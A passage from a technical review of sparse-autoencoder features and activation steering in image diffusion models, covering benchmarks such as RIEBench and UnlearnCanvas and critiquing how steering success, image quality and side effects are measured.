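| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 88.6 | 37.1 | Local detail |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 98.9 | 34.7 | Colour, texture and style |

(The paper's own table labels the two regions the other way round from its text. The columns here follow the text.)

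All four blocks have recognisable features. Individual neurons scored only 0.65 to 0.67 on the same similarity test. The blocks differ greatly in how their features change a picture. Features of mid.0 respond to specific things, such as necks or the lower right part of a face, yet most injections there have very subtle effects. This block sits at the U-Net's innermost layer, where Kwon and colleagues found their smile vectors. Those vectors came from training on the output, in models that mostly drew faces, so a single SAE feature in SDXL Turbo won't necessarily have as strong an effect.

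The effects of features in up.0.0 depend on context. With an empty prompt, the features produce abstract images with no obvious connection to the pictures that activate them. Surkov and colleagues examined the block's nine most active features on a prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue. Six of them, including features for suit buttons and collars, had the expected effect when weakened or strengthened, while the other three, including one for pavilions, did not. The effects of Bau and colleagues' door units had depended on context in the same way.

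Surkov and colleagues used the same labels to test how well the features of down.2.1 recognize concepts and how well they control them. The language model GPT-4o wrote a short caption for each feature, such as "Yarn and Knitting Textiles", based on pictures with low, rising and high activation. The captions had an average CLIP similarity of 0.21 with pictures that strongly activated the feature, compared with 0.12 for random pictures and 0.25 for pictures generated from the captions themselves. On prompts that closely matched a feature's caption, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of the pictures and missed the other 40%. On random prompts, it was active in 6%.

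They then ran the model on an empty prompt, switched off the block's other features and injected one feature at several times its average active value. The resulting pictures scored an average of 0.19 against the captions, close to the 0.21 for pictures that activated the feature naturally. GPT-4o wrote the captions without seeing these pictures, so the result is better evidence than Daujotas's previews that a feature that responds to a concept can also be used to produce it. But the test covered only one block, and an empty prompt contains nothing that could compete with the injected concept. The average also doesn't show how many features failed.

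### Moving features from one picture to another

RIEBench, a benchmark that Surkov and colleagues built, tests editing under more realistic conditions. Each case has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a bunny in one and a pig in the other. The procedure for turning the bunny into a pig is as follows:

1. Generate both pictures from the same noise, and let a segmentation model mark the bunny and the pig.
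2. Inside each marked region, compute every feature's share of the total activation.
3. Rank the features by their share in the pig minus their share in the bunny.
4. Generate the bunny picture again, adding the features at the top of the ranking and subtracting those at the bottom.

The benchmark has 296 cases across nine kinds of edit, after the researchers discarded pairs where an object was missing or the marking was wrong. It scores each edit by its CLIP similarity to the new prompt and its visual distance (LPIPS) from the original picture, so methods can be compared at the same amount of change. Surkov and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons and with plain activation steering, which moves the whole update from one region to the other.

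SAE features gave the best trade-off in eight of the nine kinds of edit. Plain steering was also highly effective, and the SAE edits became more like it as more features were transferred. This is expected, because all the active features add up to nearly the whole update. The SAE helps because it allows only part of the update to be transferred.

Deleting objects was the exception, because the object often moved to another place in the picture instead of disappearing. This happened in an attempt to remove a laptop from a lion's table, probably because the prompt still mentions a laptop and the edit suppresses it only inside the marked region, so the model can draw it elsewhere.

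RIEBench shows that SAE features encode much of the difference between a pig and a bunny. It is weaker evidence for the original hope of one control per concept, because an edit could transfer 160 features at once, and these are chosen by ranking the features of a picture that already contains a pig. The method doesn't require finding a feature labelled "pig" and checking that it produces a pig.

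The rankings are further evidence that the blocks have different roles. Features from up.0.1 dominated changes of colour, material, background and style, while those from up.0.0 dominated the other types of change. The composition block, down.2.1, rarely contributed, perhaps because the two pictures share their noise and most of their prompt, so their layouts are already similar.

### Steering through the text encoder

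*Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) applied an SAE to the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into vectors for the diffusion model. Many image generators use the same few text encoders, so one SAE can work with more than one generator. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the SAE on activations from the tenth of the encoder's 12 layers.

The user describes a concept in a phrase instead of picking a feature. If $x$ is the prompt's embedding, $x_C$ the phrase's embedding and $z(x_C)$ the list of feature values that the SAE assigns to the phrase, the generator receives

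$$x' = x + \lambda\,W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x_C).$$

The SAE is trained to reconstruct its input, so $W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x_C)$ is approximately the phrase's embedding minus a constant offset. The method is therefore nearly the same as adding the phrase's embedding, or subtracting it if $\lambda$ is negative, with the SAE as a filter. The main comparison doesn't include a method that subtracts the phrase's embedding without an SAE, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributes.

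There is strong evidence that steering can remove a concept. On the I2P prompts, steering at $\lambda = -0.5$ reduced the share of images with nudity from 17.8% to 0.36%, compared with 0.45% for the next best method and 3.77% for the h-space vectors of Li and colleagues. Across four collections of prompts designed to defeat safety measures, the average fell from 87.1% to 4.3%. On ordinary captions, FID rose from 16.7 to 18.7 and the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 30.8. Twenty-two people compared the visual quality of steered and unsteered pictures, choosing the steered picture 44.7% of the time, the unsteered one 44.9%, and neither in the remaining cases. They did not judge how much of the original picture survived.

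Kim and Ghadiyaram show examples of adding concepts: a close-up of a dog becomes a full view, a car turns blue, and trees lose their leaves in winter. They note that higher steering strengths can alter objects that should stay the same, such as a bench in the winter scene.

There is much less evidence that the individual features are recognisable. The main experiments do not measure whether each feature tracks a single concept, and removal can succeed even if none does, because the phrase activates a combination of features. The share of images with nudity also changed little with dictionary size, staying between 0.36% and 0.53% for dictionaries of 3,072 to 49,152 features. If removal depended on the concept having its own feature, a dictionary 16 times larger might have helped.

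### Finding a concept's features and reversing them

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, pick out particular features and suppress them inside the U-Net. They used one SAE for objects and one for styles, each on the output of a single cross-attention block, and trained both on activations from all 50 denoising steps. To find the features for "butterfly", they compare pictures with and without butterflies at each step:

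$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}} - \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}}.$$

Here $\mu_i^{+}$ is the average activation of feature $i$ when the concept is present, and $\mu_i^{-}$ is the average when it is absent. A feature that accounts for 4% of the total activation in butterfly pictures and 0.5% in other pictures scores 0.035. A feature that accounts for 6% in both scores zero, so features that are active everywhere are filtered out. RIEBench ranks its features in much the same way.

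During generation, the method changes a selected feature's value $z_i$ only where it exceeds its average over all the test pictures:

$$z_i' = \gamma\,\mu_i^{+}\,z_i, \qquad \gamma < 0.$$

With $\gamma = -1$, $\mu_i^{+} = 2$ and $z_i = 3$, the new value is −6. The feature's contribution to the activation changes from $3d_i$ to $-6d_i$, which goes well beyond deleting it. Like CASteer's mirror image, the rule subtracts more where the concept is stronger. The rule has no effect where the feature is inactive.

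Cywiński and Deja used the feature values to classify which of 20 objects a picture would show. They took the activations from the unprompted pass so that the classifier could not rely on the prompt. An average of 1.9 selected features per object gave high accuracy at most denoising steps. The features were also active in the parts of the pictures that showed butterflies or brick patterns. However, a random set of the same number of features classified the objects far better than chance. Features without the highest scores therefore also carry information about an object, and some of that information may remain after the method reverses the highest-scoring ones.

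To test control, they used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects whose authors supply classifiers to judge the images. The table compares SAeUron with the strongest rival in each task, both of which fine-tune the model:

| Task | Method | Concept removed | Others of the same kind kept | Other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Styles | ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
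| Objects | SAeUron | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| Objects | SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

The last column gives the accuracy on objects when the method removes a style, and on styles when it removes an object. SAeUron removes styles with few side effects. Removing an object is harder and does more damage. The classifier no longer recognised the requested style in 23% of the pictures, whereas SalUn preserved styles almost perfectly. Cywiński and Deja used the same settings for every style but had to tune the strength and the score threshold for each object.

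SAeUron also kept working when it removed six styles together and when it faced prompts optimised to bring back a removed concept. It was less accurate on concepts absent from the SAE's training data, so the SAE's features can't be assumed to cover every concept. These scores measure whether a classifier recognises what is in a picture. Later studies measured the artefacts that SAeUron and SDXL Turbo features leave in images.

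Several later methods use labels to tie SAE features to chosen concepts. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains a supervised SAE for removing concepts. *CASL* first trains an ordinary SAE on U-Net activations, then uses labels to learn which combination of features matches a human-defined concept. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training objective that separates the feature patterns of different concepts. A concept can still use many features, as long as its overall pattern differs from those of other concepts. All three methods need people to specify the concepts, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

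### Features over the course of denoising

Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs on pictures made in one step, but the SAEs also reconstructed activations well throughout the four-step process and the 20-step process of the original SDXL, so each denoising step may not need its own catalogue of features. Example pictures show the same features steering both models. Features from a similar SAE for layer 18 of Flux.1 [schnell] also worked in Flux.1 [dev] with 25 steps, when injected into every layer from the 18th onwards.

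In SDXL, the transfer worked only after an adjustment for classifier-free guidance. Adding a tiger-stripe feature to both the prompted and the unprompted pass produced no visible stripes, even at double strength. Adding it to the prompted pass and subtracting it from the unprompted one worked best. This fits the guidance formula, which multiplies equal shifts in the two passes by 1 but opposite shifts by $w - (1 - w) = 2w - 1$, or 9 at $w = 5$. An injection can therefore fail because of the sampler, even if the feature is sound.

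Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, wanted one SAE to follow the changes between steps. They worked on PixArt, a diffusion transformer with 28 layers, and trained an SAE for each layer. Before encoding an activation $x$, their SAE rescales and shifts it by amounts that depend on the denoising step $t$:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t.$$

The features stay the same at every step. On new data, adding the time-dependent part raised the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of the image positions helped more, raising it to 0.962 without the time-dependent part and 0.964 with it. The SAEs also allow 5% of their 73,728 features to be active, or about 3,700, compared with 10 to 160 in SDXL Turbo. Accurate reconstruction is less surprising with so many active features.

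Huang and colleagues also describe features for object classes, parts of a scene and three-dimensional structure, and use them for image editing and style transfer. The reconstruction figures are weak evidence of recognition or control, since an SAE could reconstruct activations accurately with features that mix concepts. Xu and colleagues later tested control directly in diffusion transformers.

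In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) instead used separate SAEs for the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They labelled features using vision networks rather than a language model. The networks named and outlined the objects in 40,000 generated pictures, and a feature received an object's name if the region where the feature was active overlapped the object's outline by more than 0.5, measured as in GAN Dissection.

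These labels made it possible to predict where the objects in a prompt would appear. At the first step, when the model's estimate of the picture still shows nothing identifiable, the predicted regions already overlapped the final ones by about 0.26. The predictions improved up to the middle step and changed little afterwards. The features also became more distinct from each other as denoising went on.

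To test control over layout, they tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture by amplifying its features there and suppressing them elsewhere. No single strength suited every object. Tinaz and colleagues therefore multiplied the strength $\beta$ at each position by the length of the SAE's list of feature values there:

$$\beta_p = \beta\,\|z_p\|.$$

The injected feature's value is $\beta$ times the length of the vector of feature values at the same position, which keeps it in proportion to the other features there. If two features are active with values 3 and 4, the length is 5 and the injected feature gets the value $5\beta$. For changes of style, which affect the whole picture, a fixed total strength was divided among the positions in proportion to these lengths.

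The layout test used ten objects and all four quarters, so random placement would succeed 25% of the time. The style test used features for cartoons, beaches and paintings on 1,000 prompts. Any increase in CLIP similarity to the feature's labels counted as a success.

| Stage | Object in the requested quarter | Style edit succeeded | Visual change from the style edit (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
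| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

Injecting features at the early stage could move objects, but injecting a style feature then rearranged the scene without giving it the style. Injecting style features at the middle stage changed the style and mostly left the layout alone. In one case, injecting a book feature at the middle stage turned a teacup into a book instead of moving the existing book.

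The style percentages overstate the effect. At the final stage, edits counted as successful in 78% of pictures, although the only visible effect was a slight change of texture. Even at the middle stage, the average CLIP similarity rose by just 0.021. The layout edits needed $\beta = 4000$, which gives an injected feature 4,000 times the combined length of all the feature values at its position, far beyond anything in normal use. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that skip connections and the unprompted pass carry the original layout around the edit, so that only a very strong injection can override it. They report no measure of image damage for this test.

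They also used different strengths at different stages, with $\beta = 400$ in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so the fall from 80% to 35% might partly reflect the weaker injection. But middle-stage injections at 400 already distorted the image without moving the objects, which suggests that stronger injections would mainly have added distortion. By the final step, the features locate objects more accurately than at the start, but injecting them moves an object to the requested place no more often than chance.

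## How steering success came to be measured

A success rate depends on the rule for counting successes. Tinaz and colleagues used a lenient rule under which even edits that hardly changed the picture could count. Many other papers on modifying image generators gave no success rate.

*UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten papers on removing concepts from diffusion models. Seven removed artistic styles, and six of those judged the result only from example pictures. None of the seven measured whether the model could still produce other styles. Example pictures remain common, although whoever selects them can leave out the failures. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses them to illustrate how a cyberpunk style grows with steering strength, from faint neon accents at about 0.2 to vivid neon lighting at 0.5.

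### What reliable introduction requires

Let $p(\alpha)$ be the share of pictures that contain the concept at steering strength $\alpha$, counted over many prompts and random seeds. A vector reliably introduces a concept if it meets five conditions:

1. $p(\alpha)$ is high across prompts and seeds, including prompts unlike those used to compute the vector.
2. $p(\alpha)$ is clearly higher than $p(0)$, the rate without steering.
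3. $p(\alpha)$ is clearly higher than the rate for a random vector of the same length, added at the same layers, steps and positions.
4. $p(\alpha)$ rises with $\alpha$ over a usable range.
5. The rest of the picture stays nearly the same, and its quality holds up.

The second condition matters because many prompts produce the concept without steering. A prompt about people in the snow, for example, will produce plenty of hats at $\alpha = 0$. The third matters because any large disturbance changes the picture, and some of these changes will happen to resemble the concept. A vector that only blurs the image might be mistaken for one that adds "watercolour".

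One random vector isn't enough for this comparison. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a study of language models, used 5 random vectors at most strengths and 50 at one of them. A steering vector that is no better than a random one would still beat all $K$ random vectors with probability $1/(K+1)$, which is 17% for $K = 5$ and 2% for $K = 50$.

The type of random vector also matters. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a vector drawn uniformly from all directions may have little effect, as Haas and colleagues found at small strengths in h-space. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control for language models in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They assigned their training examples to the "with" and "without" groups at random, then took the difference of averages as usual. The resulting vector reflects how activations normally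 vary but has no systematic connection to the concept.

Image researchers have used random controls less often, and not always on activations. *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) compares a direction derived from the prompt with a random one in a diffusion model's starting noise. Rotating the noise by the same angle changed the picture's CLIP vector more with the prompt-derived direction than with the random one.

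### Checking whether the concept is present

A classifier gives a yes or no for each picture, but it can be unreliable on pictures unlike its training data. Zhang and colleagues report that a style classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks, recognised the style of 85.4% of real paintings but only 56.7% of pictures from a diffusion model. Part of this gap may exist because the diffusion model drew the styles badly, which the score can't distinguish from classifier error.

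CLIP similarity needs no training for a new concept, since CLIP can compare a picture with any phrase. SigLIP, a later network of the same kind, serves the same purpose. *MidSteer* (2026) uses the CLIP score to measure both ordinary objects and unsafe content. But no score marks the point at which a concept is present. After CASteer had removed Snoopy, for example, the score was still 48.5. An average rise of 0.05 could also mean that every picture's score rose slightly, or that one in five rose by 0.25 and the rest stayed the same.

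Even a small detail of the formula can create an apparent effect. To measure a change of style, *SteeringDiffusion* (2026) averages the CLIP vectors of reference pictures into a prototype $\mu$ and computes

$$\Delta = \max\big(0,\ \cos(f(x_{\text{steer}}), \mu) - \cos(f(x_{\text{base}}), \mu)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the CLIP vector of a picture. The maximum replaces every move away from the style with zero. If a useless vector raised the similarity by 0.02 in half the pictures and lowered it by 0.02 in the other half, the average of $\Delta$ would be 0.01 instead of 0.

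Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, are more flexible judges. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used one in a blind test in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. They tested eight concepts, such as happy versus sad, on three models that generate text and images token by token rather than by denoising. Each concept had 20 prompts that favoured neither side. For each prompt, the judge received the steered and unsteered pictures in random order and had to pick the one that showed more happiness or the one that showed more sadness, with the question chosen at random. The concept rate is the share of correct picks, with ties counted as failures.

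A judge that always guessed and never called a tie would be right half the time, so a concept rate of 0.5 can mean that steering had no effect. The judge is also asked which picture shows more of the concept, so a faint smile is enough to succeed. Zeng and colleagues used only one random seed, which leaves part of the first condition untested.

They also compared the judge with human raters, using Cohen's kappa:

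$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. They found $\kappa = 0.62$. If chance agreement were one half, this would mean agreement in 81% of cases and disagreement in 19%, which is larger than the few percentage points that often separate two steering methods.

### UnlearnCanvas and the ruined picture

Zhang and colleagues wanted a test in which classifiers would be accurate. They collected photographs of 20 kinds of object and converted each one into 60 styles (later papers use 50). They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures and trained classifiers on them. On pictures from the fine-tuned model, the style classifier was 98% accurate. If a method is supposed to remove horses, the benchmark computes three accuracies:

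- **Unlearning accuracy** is the share of pictures from horse prompts that the classifier does not label as horses.
- **In-domain retain accuracy** is the share of pictures from prompts for other objects that still receive the right object label.
- **Cross-domain retain accuracy** is the share of pictures from unrelated style prompts that still receive the right style label.

When the target is a style, styles and objects swap roles. Cywiński and Deja used these accuracies to compare SAeUron with other methods.

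Unlearning accuracy counts any wrong label as a success, regardless of how the picture looks. The classifier must assign one of 20 object labels even to pure noise, and a random label would be something other than "horse" 95% of the time. The two retain accuracies come from prompts that don't involve the target, so they don't measure damage to the horse pictures. A method that turned every horse picture into noise and left pictures from all other prompts unchanged could score about 95% on unlearning accuracy and 100% on both retain accuracies.

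The fine-tuning method ESD removed objects with an unlearning accuracy of 92.2%, higher than SalUn's. When Zhang and colleagues checked which labels ESD's pictures received instead, the most common were "Sea" and "Trees", because the pictures contained no identifiable object and resembled waves or foliage. ESD scored relatively poorly at removing the sea, perhaps because its ruined pictures still looked like it. SalUn's pictures received 11 different labels and kept some recognisable outlines.

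ESD's low retain accuracies, 55.8% and 44.2%, were a warning sign in this case. But a steering method that acts only where it detects a horse could ruin the horse pictures just as badly without lowering either accuracy.

The retain accuracies also depend on which prompts the researchers check. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove combinations such as "dogs in Van Gogh style" while keeping other dogs and other Van Gogh pictures. After ESD, only 4.9% of pictures with the same style and a different object were still correct, and only 14.7% of those with the same object in a different style. Pictures for unrelated prompts were still correct 84.4% of the time, so a test on those prompts alone would have missed most of the damage.

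A model with high unlearning accuracy can still produce the removed concept for some prompts. When Zhang and colleagues optimised prompts to bring a removed concept back, the unlearning accuracy of all nine methods they tested fell below 60%.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that the three accuracies ignore visual quality. They average the accuracies with a fourth number, the share of pictures without visible artefacts. This improves the measure, but high scores can still offset a very low one. A method with three perfect accuracies and artefacts in every picture would score 75%.

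For language models, Yang and colleagues instead use the harmonic mean of three ratings between 0 and 2: how clearly the text expresses the concept ($C$), how relevant it is to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$).

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. For example, a text with perfect ratings of 2 for concept and relevance but 0 for fluency scores 0, while an ordinary average would give it 1.33. The same formula would work for images, with ratings for the concept, picture quality and preservation of other content.

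### Measuring quality

UnlearnCanvas does report image quality separately, as FID. This measure passes two sets of pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the resulting vectors:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

FID compares two sets of pictures without regard to which picture belongs to which prompt. If steering shuffled the pictures so that every prompt received another prompt's picture, FID against the originals would be zero. A few badly damaged pictures may also barely change the mean and covariance of a large set, and FID estimates from small sets are unreliable.

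FID also depends on which pictures the steered ones are compared with. When the comparison set is real photographs, FID measures realism, so successfully steering toward a pencil sketch worsens the score. *MidSteer* compares steered pictures with unsteered ones, so its FID measures how much steering changed the pictures, including the change the user asked for.

Aesthetic scores come from networks trained to predict how highly people rate a picture. The networks score each picture separately, but a picture can score well without containing the concept or resembling the original. For example, steering that replaced a cluttered kitchen with a sunset could raise the score.

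An artefact rate is the share of pictures with visible defects. It measures damage directly, but the result depends on who or what judges the pictures. Cassano and colleagues compared a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, with the majority vote of 18 people on a sample of 150 pictures. The model flagged artefacts in 39.5% of the pictures steered with SAEmnesia and 10% of the unsteered ones, while the people flagged them in 90.7% of the steered pictures and none of the unsteered ones. Both errors made steering look less harmful than it was, because they shrank the difference between steered and unsteered pictures from about 91 percentage points to about 30. Cassano and colleagues also used the model to measure how often several SAE methods damage pictures, so the true rates may be higher than those measured.

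### Measuring unwanted change

To measure side effects on a single picture, researchers generate it with and without steering, using the same prompt and starting noise, and compare the two versions. LPIPS passes both through a pretrained network and compares the network's features at matching positions. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) argue in *DreamSim* that such measures respond mainly to colour and texture in small patches and miss changes in layout, pose and content. CLIP and DINO, another image network, each produce one vector for a whole picture. These vectors capture its general content better but are less sensitive to colour.

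Fu and colleagues fitted a new measure to human judgements. They generated 100,000 triplets, each with a reference picture and two variations from the same prompt, and asked people which variation looked more like the reference. Over ten rounds they discarded every triplet on which people disagreed, and they kept 20,019 that had at least six unanimous votes. They joined the vectors from DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, into one vector $f(x)$, and tuned the networks so that the distance

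$$D(x, x') = 1 - \cos\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

was smaller for the variation that people had picked. The result, DreamSim, agreed with people on 96.2% of test triplets, compared with 90.8% for the same three networks without tuning. The test contained only triplets on which everyone agreed, so its accuracy on closer cases is probably lower.

DreamSim is also less sensitive to some changes than to others. Fu and colleagues found that mirroring the reference picture affected its decisions less than removing colour or shading, and that replacing the background with noise affected them less than replacing the foreground. If a vector that adds a hat also replaces the street behind the person, DreamSim might therefore give too low a distance for the change of scene.

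When LPIPS and DreamSim are applied to a whole picture, their scores include the requested change as well as any side effects. If the edit adds a hat, researchers can mask out the region that should change and measure only the background, as Konovalova and colleagues and Xu and colleagues did. This requires an accurate mask, and it counts legitimate consequences of the edit, such as the hat's shadow on a wall, as side effects. Masking cannot be used for a change of style or lighting, such as turning a photograph into a watercolour, because the whole picture should change.

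Identity scores measure a different side effect, whether an edit makes a person look like someone else. A face-recognition network converts the faces before and after the edit into vectors, and a higher cosine similarity between the vectors indicates a closer match. The score doesn't measure changes to clothes or scenery, and it is hard to interpret when the edit is meant to alter the face, as with ageing.

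### Choosing the strength

Yang and colleagues found that stronger steering generally increases both target success and side effects in language models. A success rate at a single strength therefore depends heavily on the side effects the researchers were willing to accept.

Zeng and colleagues measure success across all strengths with one number. It is the area under a plot of the concept rate against the strength, scaled so that 1 means success for every prompt at every strength. For vectors computed from images and added at the middle layers, the area was 0.83 in one model and about 0.44 in the other two. They report quality separately. In the model that scored 0.83, at 60% of the maximum strength, the concept rate had already passed 90% of its peak and coherence was still at about 90% of its unsteered level.

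The area depends on where the sweep ends. If the concept rate rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at a strength of 5 and stays there, the area is 0.5 for a sweep that stops at 5 and 0.75 for one that stops at 10. Zeng and colleagues end each sweep just past the strength at which the output breaks down, so each vector is measured over its own usable range.

The alternative is to hold one quantity fixed. Wu and colleagues had done this for StyleGAN2 by comparing side effects at equal changes in the target attribute. With a matched budget, researchers instead compare success at an equal amount of change to the picture.

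An invented example shows how a budget works. Suppose a researcher generates 100 pictures at each of four strengths:

| Strength (invented data) | Pictures with the concept | Mean DreamSim distance from unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0 |
| Low | 38% | 0.22 |
| Medium | 71% | 0.38 |
| High | 88% | 0.61 |

With a budget of 0.3, only the low strength qualifies, and the reported rate is 38%. The rate rises to 71% with a budget of 0.4 and is the same at 0.5, because the next strength still exceeds the budget. With a budget of 0.65, it is 88%. The vector is the same in every case. Subtracting the 4% of pictures that contain the concept without steering gives gains of 34, 67 and 84 percentage points.

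The spacing of the tested strengths also affects the reported success rate. If distance and success rate both rose linearly between the low and medium strengths, a setting halfway between them would have a distance of 0.30 and a success rate of about 55%. A researcher who tested it would report about 55% at a budget of 0.3 instead of 38%.

Picking the best strength for each picture inflates the rate further. At the high strength, 12 pictures fail. Suppose 9 of them contained the concept at the medium strength. Counting a picture as a success if any strength worked would then give 97%, which no single strength achieves. This rule also inflates the rate for a useless vector. If each picture had an independent 4% chance of containing the concept at each of three strengths, the rate would be $1 - 0.96^3$, or about 12%.

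Choosing one strength for all pictures is fairer, but the reported success rate is still too optimistic if it comes from the same pictures used to choose the strength. Suppose two strengths both have a true success rate of 70%, and each is tested on 32 pictures. The standard error of each measured rate is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/32}$, or about 8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the higher of the two measured rates will average about 75%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their own choice of strengths. Choosing the strength on one set of prompts and reporting results on another removes this bias.

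The 71% in the example is itself an estimate. For a proportion $p$ from $n$ independent pictures, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.71 \pm 0.09,$$

or 62% to 80%. Another method with 75% on the same number of pictures would not be clearly better.

The interval is wider if the pictures are not independent. Suppose they come from 10 prompts with 10 seeds each, and the results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The 100 pictures then carry as much information as about 27 independent ones ($100/(1 + 9 \times 0.3)$), and the interval becomes 54% to 88%. The same problem affects human ratings. Cassano and colleagues compared their method with SAEmnesia using 927 human judgements, and give an interval of 93.9% to 96.6% for how often people preferred theirs. The judgements covered only 47 pairs of pictures, so the real uncertainty is larger.

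### A comparison at matched amounts of change

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, used matched budgets to compare three ways of controlling Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their own method relies on a language model that they trained to answer questions about the generator's activations, which they call a Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO). It works as follows:

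1. While the generator makes a picture, record the activations of all image patches at one block and denoising step.
2. Condense them with a small convolutional network into 64 vectors of the size that the language model uses.
3. Insert these vectors into the language model in place of the activations of 64 placeholder tokens, rescaled to the same lengths.
4. Add a question such as "What color is the hat?" and let the language model answer.

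Yamamoto and colleagues trained the DAO on about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 generated pictures. At step 6 of 28, when the picture is still blurred, the DAO was right 66.6% of the time about details that the prompt had left open. A vision-language model that saw the blurred picture was right 43.5% of the time, and the DAO was right 35.9% of the time without any activations. The activations therefore contained information about the finished picture that was hard to see at that stage.

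Accurate answers alone do not prove that the DAO can guide generation. To test this, Yamamoto and colleagues chose questions with a desired and an undesired answer. For a pencil sketch, one question is "What medium is the image made in?", with "Pencil." as the desired answer and "Photography." as the undesired one. If $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are the average log-likelihoods per token that the DAO gives to the two answers, the loss for one question is

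$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\big(1 + e^{-(\ell^+ - \ell^-)}\big).$$

The loss is about 2.13 when the undesired answer leads by 2 and about 0.13 when the desired answer leads by 2. A second term penalises changes in the DAO's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is. The gradient of the loss passes back through the DAO into the image generator, where it adjusts a low-rank adapter. Because the method trains an adapter, not a steering vector, its success does not show that adding one fixed vector would work.

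The first rival replaces the DAO with a vision-language model that looks at the blurred picture from step 6. The second is Concept Sliders, which also trains an adapter. Yamamoto and colleagues tested eight attributes: four artistic styles, sepia tones, a minimal composition, golden-hour lighting and rain. Each had 32 prompts that did not mention it, with one picture per prompt at each strength. The language model GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the attribute was present. For every method and attribute, they reported the highest success rate among the strengths whose mean DreamSim distance stayed within the budget:

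| Method | DreamSim up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 0.164 | 0.273 | 0.312 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.168 | 0.566 | 0.758 |
| DAO | 0.406 | 0.676 | 0.812 |

The DAO's measured advantage over Concept Sliders shrinks from 24 percentage points to 11 and then to 5 as the budget grows. Each average covers 256 pictures. If the two sets of pictures were independent samples, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 7 points at the largest budget, so the 5-point advantage there could be due to chance. The 24-point advantage at the smallest budget is much too large to be explained by chance.

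Other aspects of the comparison could favour the DAO. For every method, Yamamoto and colleagues selected the strengths on the same 32 prompts that they used for the final scores, but they tried six strengths for the DAO and only four for Concept Sliders, each double the last. For watercolour, the success rate of Concept Sliders rose from 0.19 at a budget of 0.3 to 1.00 at 0.4, while the DAO's rose from 0.84 to 0.91. An intermediate slider strength might have done much better than 0.19 within the smaller budget. They also applied the DAO's adapter only in the prompted pass of classifier-free guidance but applied the sliders in both passes, and guidance treats the two cases differently.

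The success rates depend on the judge, whose verdicts nobody compared with human judgments. A second language model agreed with the judge in over 90% of cases, but that comparison covered only whether the DAO's answers to questions were correct, not whether steering had worked. For the minimal composition attribute, a high success rate may not mean that steering worked as intended. In the example pictures, the adapter trained with the vision-language model replaced the scene with a close-up of a glowing display instead of simplifying it. That method still had success rates of 0.41 to 0.66 for this attribute, higher than the DAO's 0.31 at the smallest budget.

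All eight attributes affect most or all of the picture, so the requested change may account for much of the DreamSim distance. The comparison does not test whether a method can add a hat without changing the street. It also has no random control.

Yamamoto and colleagues did include a random control in another experiment. They used the DAO to rank 1,375 internal components of the generator, such as attention heads, by their influence on an attribute. They then generated two pictures from prompts that differed only in that attribute, such as a red door and a blue door, and replaced the top components' outputs in one with those from the other. Replacing 4 components switched the attribute in 56% of cases, and replacing 32 switched it in 86%. Replacing random components of the same kinds switched it in between 8% and 13%. In this experiment, a switch did not count if the judge labelled the picture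 broken.

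## 2025–2026: tests of whether recognisable features control generation

Surkov and colleagues had found that features in one block of SDXL Turbo could produce the concepts they responded to, but only on average and only with an empty prompt. From 2025, researchers tested more directly whether a feature that recognises a concept can also control it. The first large tests used language models.

### Doubts from language models

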